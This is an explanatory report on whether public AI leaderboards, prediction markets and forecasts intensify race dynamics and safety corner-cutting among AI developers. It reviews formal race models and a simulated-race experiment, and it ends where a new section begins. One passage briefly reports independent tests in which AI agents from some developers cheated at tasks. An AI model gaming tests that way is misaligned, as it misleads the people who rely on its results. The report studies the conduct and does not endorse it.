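# How public rankings and forecasts of AI companies' standing affect the AI race

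## What is ranked, who sees it, and what it might change

A few companies build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Anyone can follow their relative positions from day to day. Websites publish tables of scores, and gamblers trade contracts on whose model will be best at the end of the month. Experts forecast how fast the technology will advance, and newspapers use all of this to report on who is ahead. These are public signals of *standing*, a company's actual or perceived position in AI capability relative to its rivals.

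Public rankings and forecasts may only reflect a competition that would happen anyway, or they may contribute to *race dynamics*, the process in which each developer's speed or risk-taking responds to that of its rivals. Much of the worry about racing concerns *corner-cutting*, which occurs when competitive pressure leads a company to test less for safety, weaken its safeguards, disclose less or release sooner than it otherwise would have, or than it had promised. A company can race without cutting corners by hiring more people and buying more chips. Carelessness that would exist even without rivals does not count as corner-cutting in this sense.

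### The public signals

A leaderboard is a public table that orders AI models by a score from tests or user votes. The best known belongs to Arena, a company formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, they had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, and AI developers pay the company for detailed analyses of the results. Arena calls its own site "The Official AI Ranking". The software writer Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asserted that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores, but he did not trace any particular investment to them. He also distrusted the order because the model he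 used every day stood 20th.

Composite indexes combine many tests into one number. The testing firm Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index from nine evaluations, weighting knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm acknowledges that the index covers mainly English text and may not suit every use, but calls it more useful for comparing models than any other existing metric. The firm's customers include the companies it ranks, and it has advertised subscriptions to AI labs and other businesses from $3,000 a quarter (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The research group Epoch AI builds its *Epoch Capabilities Index* by fitting a single statistical model to scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) and inferring how hard each test is. Only differences between index values are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by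 assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, and a model's value can change when new data on other models arrive.

By the summer of 2026, several labs were close together at the top of these rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model scoring above 50 on its index in mid-July, up from two in early June. The three highest-scoring models came from three different labs and were within three points of one another.

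Prediction markets sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so traders and journalists read the prices as probabilities. *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026), written for a gambling site, listed Polymarket prices from 27 September 2026 that gave Google an 8% chance of having the best model in October. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), written for Taiwanese readers, reported that Google's chance was 70% on 13 October, with Anthropic at 23% and OpenAI below 1%. The contract's payout depends only on whose model tops Arena's text table at a set hour on 31 October. 吳 took the price as a verdict on the companies' technical strength, but a company's strength does not multiply in sixteen days.

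Traders and experts can also disagree. In August, traders on the exchange Kalshi paid almost 60 cents per $1 payout on a bet that Anthropic would lead one coding leaderboard at the end of the year. A panel of eight experts put the chance at 35%, slightly below OpenAI's, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The sums at stake can be small. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed about $319,000 traded in November 2026, though traders expected the company to be valued at more than $1.5 trillion. Such prices get attention partly because there is no better measure. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, *Mantic Monday*, used them to judge how badly a US government sanction had hurt the company.

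Most expert forecasts concern the pace of the whole field rather than who leads it. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In the late 2025 survey, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact by spring. In another survey, Brandt and Segal asked 350 foreign policy experts about frontier AI and the global order in 2035, and almost all thought governments were failing to keep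 pace. Even a forecast that doesn't rank companies may lead one of them to conclude that it has less time than it thought.

Journalists and research institutes then turn model scores into rankings of companies and countries. In December 2025 *Prediction markets*, a newsletter item from The Deep View, ran a headline about Google winning the 2026 AI race, based on Polymarket odds that gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March. Anthropic led Arena's table in March with 1,503 points to Google's 1,494, according to the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). The AI Index also concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", and Fortune (2026) reported that China had reduced the American lead.

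The Next Web (2026) put the remaining gap at 2.7%, based on Arena scores of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model and 1,464 for one from the Chinese company ByteDance. This percentage means very little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any prediction about which model would beat which. On the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100.

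The standard for "taking the lead" can also become looser after a forecast is made. The State of AI Report, an investor-produced annual, forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard. Its essay *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said a win on a narrow subtask would not count. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) later scored the forecast as correct because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's web development leaderboard, but noted that this was not an overall lead.

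Some rankings compare countries. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* ranks 36 countries using 42 indicators. When it placed India third, with 21.59 points against 78.6 for the United States, LatestLY reported the result to Indian readers as a place in the global AI race.

### From a published table to a skipped test

A public ranking makes AI less safe through competition only if four things happen in turn. Its publication has to change what someone believes about the companies' standing. The new belief has to lead people to move money or staff, or to change targets. Those changes have to make a company develop and release models faster, and the extra speed has to displace safety work. For example, if a table shows company B overtaking company A, A's investors, who had not noticed, might demand a response. A's managers might then move engineers to the next model and bring its release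 forward by a month by cutting a month from the testing schedule.

Any step in this story can fail. For example, the ranking might not change anyone's beliefs, because A's managers had already tried B's model and the investors have seen too many conflicting rankings to trust this one.

A ranking may also change beliefs without changing budgets, since investors can look at revenue instead and large customers can run their own tests. A company that does respond can do so in several ways. The State of AI Report's essay on a Chinese lead predicts that losing first place would force American labs to respond through price, openness, the pace of releases or new claims about evaluation. Of these, only the pace of releases is a matter of speed. Stanford HAI likewise saw the near-tie at the top of Arena's table as shifting competition toward cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. A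 poor ranking could even slow a company down if backers decided it had lost and invested elsewhere.

Raising more money does not always speed up a company's progress, because a company that lacks chips or electricity still cannot train faster next month. Engineers aiming for a place in a ranking may also tune a model to the test, which Epoch AI warns can lead its index to overrate some models. The higher score then overstates how much the technology has advanced.

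Finally, a company can move faster without becoming less careful. With more money, it can pay for both faster development and safety work, and a law or a large customer may require safety tests. Safety work suffers when it needs the same staff, computers or time as the release.

The harm requires all four steps, so moderate doubts about each step add up to a larger doubt about the harm. If each step followed from the one before 70% of the time, all four would happen about 24% of the time. These illustrative numbers assume that the steps are independent, which they may well not be. A company frightened enough to redirect its staff is probably also more willing to shorten a test.

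### The publication effect

If a researcher found that companies test their models for less time after a rival passes them on Arena, that would be evidence of race dynamics, but not evidence that Arena contributed to them. The rival's better model would have been winning customers even without the ranking.

The *publication effect* is the change caused by making a company's standing public, as distinct from the change caused by the standing itself. Y(s, 1) is the number of weeks of testing a company with true standing s does when everyone can see that standing, and Y(s, 0) is the number it does when they cannot. The publication effect is Y(s, 1) − Y(s, 0). Observers of the AI industry see a different quantity, Y(t, 1) − Y(s, 1), which is the change in testing when a company slips from s to t while the tables remain public.

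Engineers at AI companies may learn little from public rankings because they have other ways to compare models. They can try a rival's model on the day it comes out. Arena also sells developers analyses of their own results and, according to Willison, has let them test unreleased models anonymously before launch. Investors, officials and job applicants have fewer private sources, so if publishing rankings has an effect, it probably works more through them. Publication could also affect people who learn nothing new from it. For example, a board of directors may ignore a weakness that only it knows about, but find it impossible to ignore once shareholders can read about it. The State of AI Report essay makes a related point when it describes buyers, policymakers and the press as using leaderboards to coordinate their beliefs about who leads.

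Near-ties offer one way to separate the two effects. In March 2026, Arena scored xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at 1,495 points and Google at 1,494. A one-point lead corresponds to winning about 50.1% of votes, so which company ranked higher was nearly a matter of chance. (The contract text reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* would break an exact tie alphabetically, ranking Google first.) If, over many such pairs, the company just ahead raised money more easily or the company just behind hurried its next release, a difference in ability would be unlikely to explain the pattern.

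Formula changes are another opportunity, since they can alter the ranking without any change in the models. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of its evaluations, dropped one and reweighted the rest. After a later revision, Raschka recorded the same models' old and new scores, which would let a researcher identify companies that rose or fell only because of the formula. The comparison would be imperfect because Artificial Analysis made the June change to reflect a shift towards "agentic" work, in which a model carries out tasks by itself, and a company that dropped for being weak at such work might have had reason to worry anyway.

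Timing would also help, because a company that already knew its score and reacted only when the public saw it was reacting to publication. Emails, minutes or testimony in which managers give a ranking as the reason for a decision would help too, although managers may prefer to give a reason that sounds better. The cleanest method is to choose at random who sees a ranking. Researchers can do that with volunteers in a laboratory, but hardly with the few leading AI companies.

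### Capability, restraint and safety

Almost all the signals described so far concern how capable a rival's models are. Publishing this information may lead a company to speed up if it sees a rival close behind, or to take its time if it sees that it has a comfortable lead.

A company that would slow down or stop if its rivals did needs to know whether they have, and leaderboards are bad at showing this. A developer with no new entry for six months may have paused, or it may be keeping its best model to itself. The security analyst Carlos Perez told The Cipher Brief that some Chinese models are not public, so the real gap between China and the United States may be smaller or larger than published comparisons suggest.

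News of restraint has to come from elsewhere, usually from the company itself. In early December 2026, *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of AI news, carried reports that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model and that OpenAI had called for a slower pace without committing to concrete measures. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would want to verify Anthropic's delay and could do little with OpenAI's call.

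The same digest listed independent tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less often than those of other developers. Publishing such safety results might lead companies to compete on safety, if customers or regulators care about them and the tests measure the right thing. Capability indexes already include a little information of this kind. Five per cent of Artificial Analysis' index comes from office tasks on which a model scores zero if it breaks something it should have left alone, and another five per cent depends on how rarely the model makes up an answer. Both measure reliability more than safety in the wider sense.

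There are several kinds of evidence, each with a different weakness. Researchers use formal models to work out what competitors would do if they could see one another's position, using assumptions the modeller picks. In experiments, people learn their real rank, but the stakes are usually small. Sociologists and historians have studied predictions that helped to bring themselves about, and the outcome is known in cases such as the semiconductor industry's shared timetables and the Cold War "missile gap". Leaderboard data, market prices and company records come from the AI industry itself, where the stakes are real but nobody assigned the rankings at random. Published ratings in other fields have existed long enough to show how organisations adapt to them, which bears on whether safety rankings could direct the same competitive pressure towards making AI companies safer.

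## Formal models of competitors who can see each other's position

Economists and philosophers have modelled the AI race as a game in which each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A modeller can easily isolate the effect of publishing competitors' standing by holding their true standing fixed, changing only who knows it, and working out what each would then choose. Public knowledge can increase or reduce the danger, depending on which reasonable assumptions the model makes about the prize, the disaster and the role of luck.

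### Capability minus safety

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by reducing its safety level by the same amount.

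A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is *enmity*, the amount a team loses when a rival wins safely in its place. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. The range µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If µ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution gains only a tenth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, but if µ is 0.5, doing so puts it ahead of any careful rival.

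Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The derivation is short when there are only two teams.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Both teams then choose the same safety s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, the difference between a payoff of s and a payoff of s(1 − e). But the team also loses ε/2, because its AI is more dangerous by ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(2e), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With e = 1 and µ = 2, both teams are completely safe and the risk of disaster is zero. With e and µ both at 0.5, safety is 0.5 and the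 risk is 50%.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, its equilibrium safety is x/(1 + e), again with a maximum of 1. A more capable team takes more precautions because it is more likely to win despite them. The more capable team always wins, and the better of two random teams has an average capability of 2µ/3. With e = 1 and µ = 2, that average is 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 33%. With e and µ both at 0.5, the winner's average safety is 0.22 and the risk is 78%.

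When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends only on Δ, the gap between its capability and the runner-up's. Suppose e = 0.5, the gap is 0.2, and the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. The runner-up could win by going just below 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the runner-up would undercut. If the leader goes down to 0.4, the runner-up would have to go down to 0.2 to win. Winning and letting the leader win are then both worth 0.2, so the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting. In general, the runner-up gives up when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, up to 1. A leader with a close runner-up cuts safety because the runner-up would otherwise cut its own and overtake.

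The average gap between two random teams is µ/3. With e and µ both at 0.5, this is 1/6. Dividing by e gives the leader an average safety of 1/3, so the risk is 67%. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 42%. The same calculation would give 33%, which is the risk under private knowledge, but this is too low because a leader is already completely safe at a gap of 1, and any gap beyond that adds no safety to offset the small gaps.

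| Teams | Enmity e | Range µ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the formulas for two teams, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge whenever enmity is below 1 and µ is no larger than e. In these races, capability counts for little and no team is ever completely safe. When capability matters more, private knowledge is safer. Only a weak team then takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is also weak, which happens with a probability that falls as 1/µ². Under public knowledge, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and the probability of that falls only as 1/µ. With five teams, most of the danger comes from the number of competitors, and what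 they know about each other makes little difference.

Armstrong and colleagues emphasize the case in which no developer knows any capability, including its own. This case is always the safest in their model, so they call knowledge of capabilities an information hazard, meaning that learning something true can cause harm. In 2013 they thought AI developers were close to such ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it. That description no longer fits a company that tests its own models every day. A public ranking can at most move such a company from private knowledge to public knowledge, and the model has no general result on whether that move makes the race safer.

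### When a small lead decides the race

In this model the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They keep the payoffs and the one-for-one trade between safety and performance, with two states as the competitors. But state i now beats state j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))),

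where k is capability minus safety, exp is the exponential function, and m is *decisiveness*, how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, so nobody has a reason to give up any safety. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration has an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44. Armstrong's formulas give a 49% risk for these values whether capabilities are private or public, so the example is useful for seeing the effect of luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge above a decisiveness of about 6, and safer below it.

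Luck has this effect because it matters most in a tight contest. Two states that can see they are level perform almost equally well. Once luck plays a larger part, sacrificing safety no longer makes winning much more certain, and both quickly become more careful. Under private knowledge, the eventual winner is usually well ahead, so a little more luck hardly changes its odds or its choices. A state that is far behind without knowing it keeps taking risks, although it would have given up if it had seen the gap.

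Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues connect it with how well researchers understand the path ahead, using the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was moving to a crash programme that took 0.4% of its GDP by 1944. This sequence fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the United States had entered the war in between.

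Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is closer to the real industry, where AI companies all train and release their own systems. The risk is also higher in this version. The more the loser's precautions matter for the overall risk, the less cautious each state is, because caution slows it down while part of the benefit goes to its rival.

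### When disaster is worse than losing

Both models limit how bad a disaster can be by setting its payoff to zero, so a team at maximum enmity is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success. This is a strange assumption if the disaster could be human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives disaster its own cost, which can be greater than the value of winning. In its model, two governments know the capability gap between them and choose either to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

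If a catastrophe would do enough harm, both governments pause out of self-interest. If it would do little harm, both race, and this is more likely when they are nearly level because they are then most tempted to sprint. At some levels of harm in between, each would pause if it could count on the other to do so. In other cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to catch up. So a large, visible gap does not necessarily calm a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap increases risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low.

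*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, players remain highly reckless even when they fear being wiped out much more than they value victory, if the technology gives a strong advantage to whoever develops it most recklessly. The two models may disagree partly because players in this one choose how tightly to restrict the technology, while the governments in Roussel and colleagues' model can only pause or race. A player who can adjust its restrictions can always be slightly less careful than its rival, which can be enough to win everything in a decisive contest.

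### Seeing a rival stop

In all of these models, what a company may know about a rival is its capability, not whether it has slowed down. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and build a model in which stopping is the central decision.

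Two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's technology is better. A disaster could end both firms' profits forever. The risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. As the technology advances, moving a step ahead of an equally advanced rival adds less and less to profits relative to the danger. At some point the step is no longer worth taking, even if the rival has stopped and the firm could pull ahead unopposed. From then on, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Neither risks being overtaken by stopping first, so the race ends at that point or earlier.

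Firms can still race a good deal even when they see each other's position perfectly. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 even without a gain in market share, while the danger starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, the technology stops at level 1.0. If market share depends on who is ahead, with a sensitivity of 1, the technology can reach 3.5.

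If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, a firm that stops alone falls behind until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, which makes disaster certain. There can also be equilibria in which both stop. If news travels faster and the firms trust each other to be rational, every equilibrium ends in a stop. But each firm would rather stop second, so both may race past the safe point while they wait, though not as far when news travels faster.

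Faster news can make things worse when the firms trust each other less. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. In their numerical example the odds that the rival is rational are only 0.09 to 1, or about 8%. The payoffs, per unit of current profit, show why a firm might consider stopping anyway:

- If both firms stop at once, each gets 10.
- If both race forever, each gets about 1.2.
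- A firm that stops while its rival never does gets about 0.7.
- A firm that keeps going until it sees its rival stop gets about 5.1 if the news takes 2.3 units of time on average, and about 7.9 if it takes 0.56.

While either firm is still racing, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average. If a firm takes more than 2.3 units on average to learn that its rival has stopped, rational firms can stop together on a common date, because waiting for proof would be too risky. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting is less risky and therefore tempting, so each firm waits for the other and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 units, a firm can risk stopping first, since a rational rival will notice and follow in time. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end the restraint that a large improvement would support.

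The news in this model is conclusive when it comes. A company's absence from the leaderboards is closer to the model's silence.

### Warnings that reveal progress

A company can also reveal its standing as a side effect of a safety warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to issue a public warning, like Anthropic's in April about its Mythos model. A warning lets defenders fix vulnerable software, but a competitor can also infer from it that the lab has probably built an advanced model, since advanced models are more likely to have dangerous capabilities.

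Let q be the probability that a lab with such evidence is advanced, and u the probability at which the competitor is indifferent between its planned schedule and a faster one. A warning brings the lab a benefit b, minus a reporting cost that varies from case to case. If the competitor speeds up in pursuit, an advanced lab loses K_H and a less advanced lab loses a smaller amount K_L, because it had less of a lead to protect. When q is no greater than u, warnings never trigger pursuit. When q is greater, the competitor pursues after a fraction b/b† of warnings, up to all of them, where

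b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

With q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and b = 1, b† is 2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/0.2 = 2.8, so the competitor speeds up after 1/2.8, or 36%, of warnings.

It does not speed up every time because the labs with the most to lose learn to keep quiet. At a pursuit rate of 36%, a warning is worth 0.29 to an advanced lab before reporting costs and 0.64 to a less advanced one, so advanced labs warn less than half as often. This brings the share of advanced labs among those that warn down from 60% to 40%, exactly the level at which the competitor does not mind either way. If it pursued after half of all warnings, no advanced lab would issue one, and a warning would be no reason to hurry. (With these particular numbers there is a second equilibrium, in which all labs stay silent for fear of pursuit. Ding sets it aside because it depends on the competitor assuming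 that any lab that broke the silence must be advanced.)

Rewarding labs for issuing warnings also makes the competitor pursue more often. If a subsidy doubles b from 1 to 2, labs issue twice as many warnings and the competitor pursues after 71% of them, so pursuit becomes four times as common. An observer who looked only at the warnings would miss this increase, because 40% of them still come from advanced labs.

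In Ding's model, voluntary warnings make everyone safer on balance if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt the lab too. Such a lab warns only when the defenders' work reduces the risk by more than a faster rival increases it. Outside rewards, including publicity, remove this guarantee. A confidential channel to defenders also helps. In another of Ding's examples, adding one alongside public warnings cut the share of public warnings that led to pursuit from 61% to 8% and made the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

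A high place on a capability leaderboard gives competitors the same information about progress as a warning does, and more directly, but it doesn't show defenders what to fix. By Ding's reasoning, the case for publishing the ranking is therefore weaker than the case for publishing a warning.

### Leads that discourage rivals

In Ding's model, pursuing the leader makes sense only because the competitor can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would make accelerating less attractive. According to Ding, two other working papers from 2026 examine this possibility. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao and co-authors consider milestones that show a rival both that the goal is feasible and that it is further behind than it thought. They find that firms disclose such milestones when the discouragement outweighs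 the encouragement.

An earlier version, *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek 2021), shows how the discouragement works. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each chooses how hard to work. Suppose the patent is worth 1, effort costs half its square, and the firms do not discount the future. If each can see the other's progress, Kocourek's equations give both an effort of 0.36 at the start. When one firm makes its first breakthrough, the other's effort falls to 0.25, since it will now probably lose. If the laggard catches up anyway, both firms raise their effort to 0.67, the leader from 0.38 and the laggard from 0.25.

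A firm that can choose what to reveal has to guess which kind of rival it faces. In Kocourek's model, a firm never reveals a breakthrough once it knows that its rival has made one, and reveals at once only when research is so hard that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. Both firms in this model do better when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory or impossible. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) found that very strong rewards for winning can also discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs.

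Disclosure can also discourage or encourage rivals. In Gill's model, from *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2004), a leader sometimes publishes results that help its rival, because doing so shows that it is committed to the project and may persuade the rival to leave. The literature review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which one firm's early success instead encourages the other by showing that the problem is easier than it seemed. There is some evidence of discouragement in medicine, where *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024), a study of clinical trials, found that certain disclosures by competitors deterred firms from investing in the same therapeutic area.

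Publication may also have no effect on welfare. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, models firms that each have their own partial information about a risky project and compete to invest first. When the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, competition eliminates all the profit, however much they disclose.

These patent and investment models describe effort and timing but have no safety variable, so a rival who is spurred on in Kocourek's model works harder without becoming less careful.

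### Which assumptions fit a close contest

Whether publishing companies' positions raises or lowers risk depends mostly on the gap between them. The risks of 33% and 42% in Armstrong's model are averages over all the gaps that could arise by chance, whereas the leading AI companies are close together. In the same model, a leader with capability x and a lead of Δ chooses a safety of x/(1 + e) if it cannot see its rival and Δ/e if it can. Publication therefore makes it less safe whenever its lead is smaller than xe/(1 + e), which is half its capability at e = 1 and a third at e = 0.5. For example, at e = 1, a leader with a capability of 1.5 and a lead of 0.1 would choose a safety of 0.75 if it could not see its rival and 0.1 if it could.

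This result describes a leader with no idea of its rival's position, so it is weaker evidence against public rankings than it seems. AI companies can already test each other's released models, so a ranking that confirms a close race should change little. Ranking unreleased models would have a larger effect, but public leaderboards mostly leave them out.

Decisiveness is harder to judge. A company that loses first place on a leaderboard this month may regain it next month, and the companies below it still have customers. This suggests that small leads decide little and that visibility reduces risk. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and each new AI model largely is. A company that expects its next model to do most of the research on the one after might also believe that a few months' lead would become permanent. Risk depends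 on what the companies believe about decisiveness, because they choose their precautions before anyone knows how decisive the race was.

The discouragement models fit the leading developers poorly, because none of them is far enough behind to give up. They fit smaller developers better. A public ranking might lead a lab in fifteenth place to leave the race, and in Armstrong's model with public knowledge, having fewer teams always reduces risk. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits what Hassabis and Amodei said about pausing, but capability rankings do not provide the news the model depends on.

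In all these models, only the competitors receive the news, apart from the defenders in Ding's. Nobody in them buys shares, recruits engineers or writes export controls, although outsiders like these have the most to learn from a public ranking. The models that include safety assume that a competitor can gain ground by giving some of it up. They can show how much safety a company would trade for speed under that assumption, but they can't show whether a real company faces that trade-off or whether its investors push it to accept, because both depend on how people and firms behave.

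## Experiments on people who know their rank

A competitor in a race model gives up safety whenever it benefits from doing so. Real people also care about pride and getting even, and they misjudge risks. Researchers have observed people competing in a simulated AI race, online prediction contests, a dull office task and Olympic weightlifting. In some of these studies, people were randomly assigned to see the rankings or not, so the researchers could directly measure the effect of seeing them.

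### An AI race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

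In each round, each player got 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Most of the money was in a final prize of 100 units, worth £2, which went to the player with the most steps or was shared if they tied. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

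These rules make the contest highly decisive, in the terms of the race models, and strongly reward being slightly less careful than a careful rival. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe once and the other does not react, the player who chose Unsafe wins by half a step with a setback risk of 6.7%, and can expect about 103 units.

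Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They had preregistered predictions that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would affect their choices in the race. Instead, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at either level of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

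The 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may not fully explain that rate. The three groups played on separate dates, so players were not randomly assigned to them, and 69% of players in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and found that the rival's last move mattered most. When a player in a level race had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607), enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. The model they had registered in advance gives a coefficient of only 0.282, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). That model accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others overall, so part of the larger estimate may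 reflect those differences rather than reactions to a rival.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). This effect is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe move, each step of lead instead raised the estimated odds by around 20%. If the analysis assumes that a lead has the same effect in every situation, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but the estimate is close to zero.

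Cause and effect are hard to separate here because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. Reckless players are therefore often in the lead, so even if being ahead makes players more cautious, the results might not show it. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would have solved this problem.

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who each follow one of four simple rules, such as always choosing Safe, or starting Safe and then copying the rival. When the maximum risk is 90%, starting Safe and then copying is the only equilibrium. This is because a player who follows that rule against an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the whole race, and so avoids the winner's risk of a setback. Coming second in the AI race, however, doesn't protect a company from its own accidents or the leader's.

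After every round, all players saw both sides' positions, earnings, risks and latest choices. Because no group raced without this information, the experiment measures how people respond to standing but cannot isolate the effect of publishing standings. Its clearest result concerns a rival's decision to take a risk, which capability leaderboards do not show.

### Contests with the leaderboard hidden

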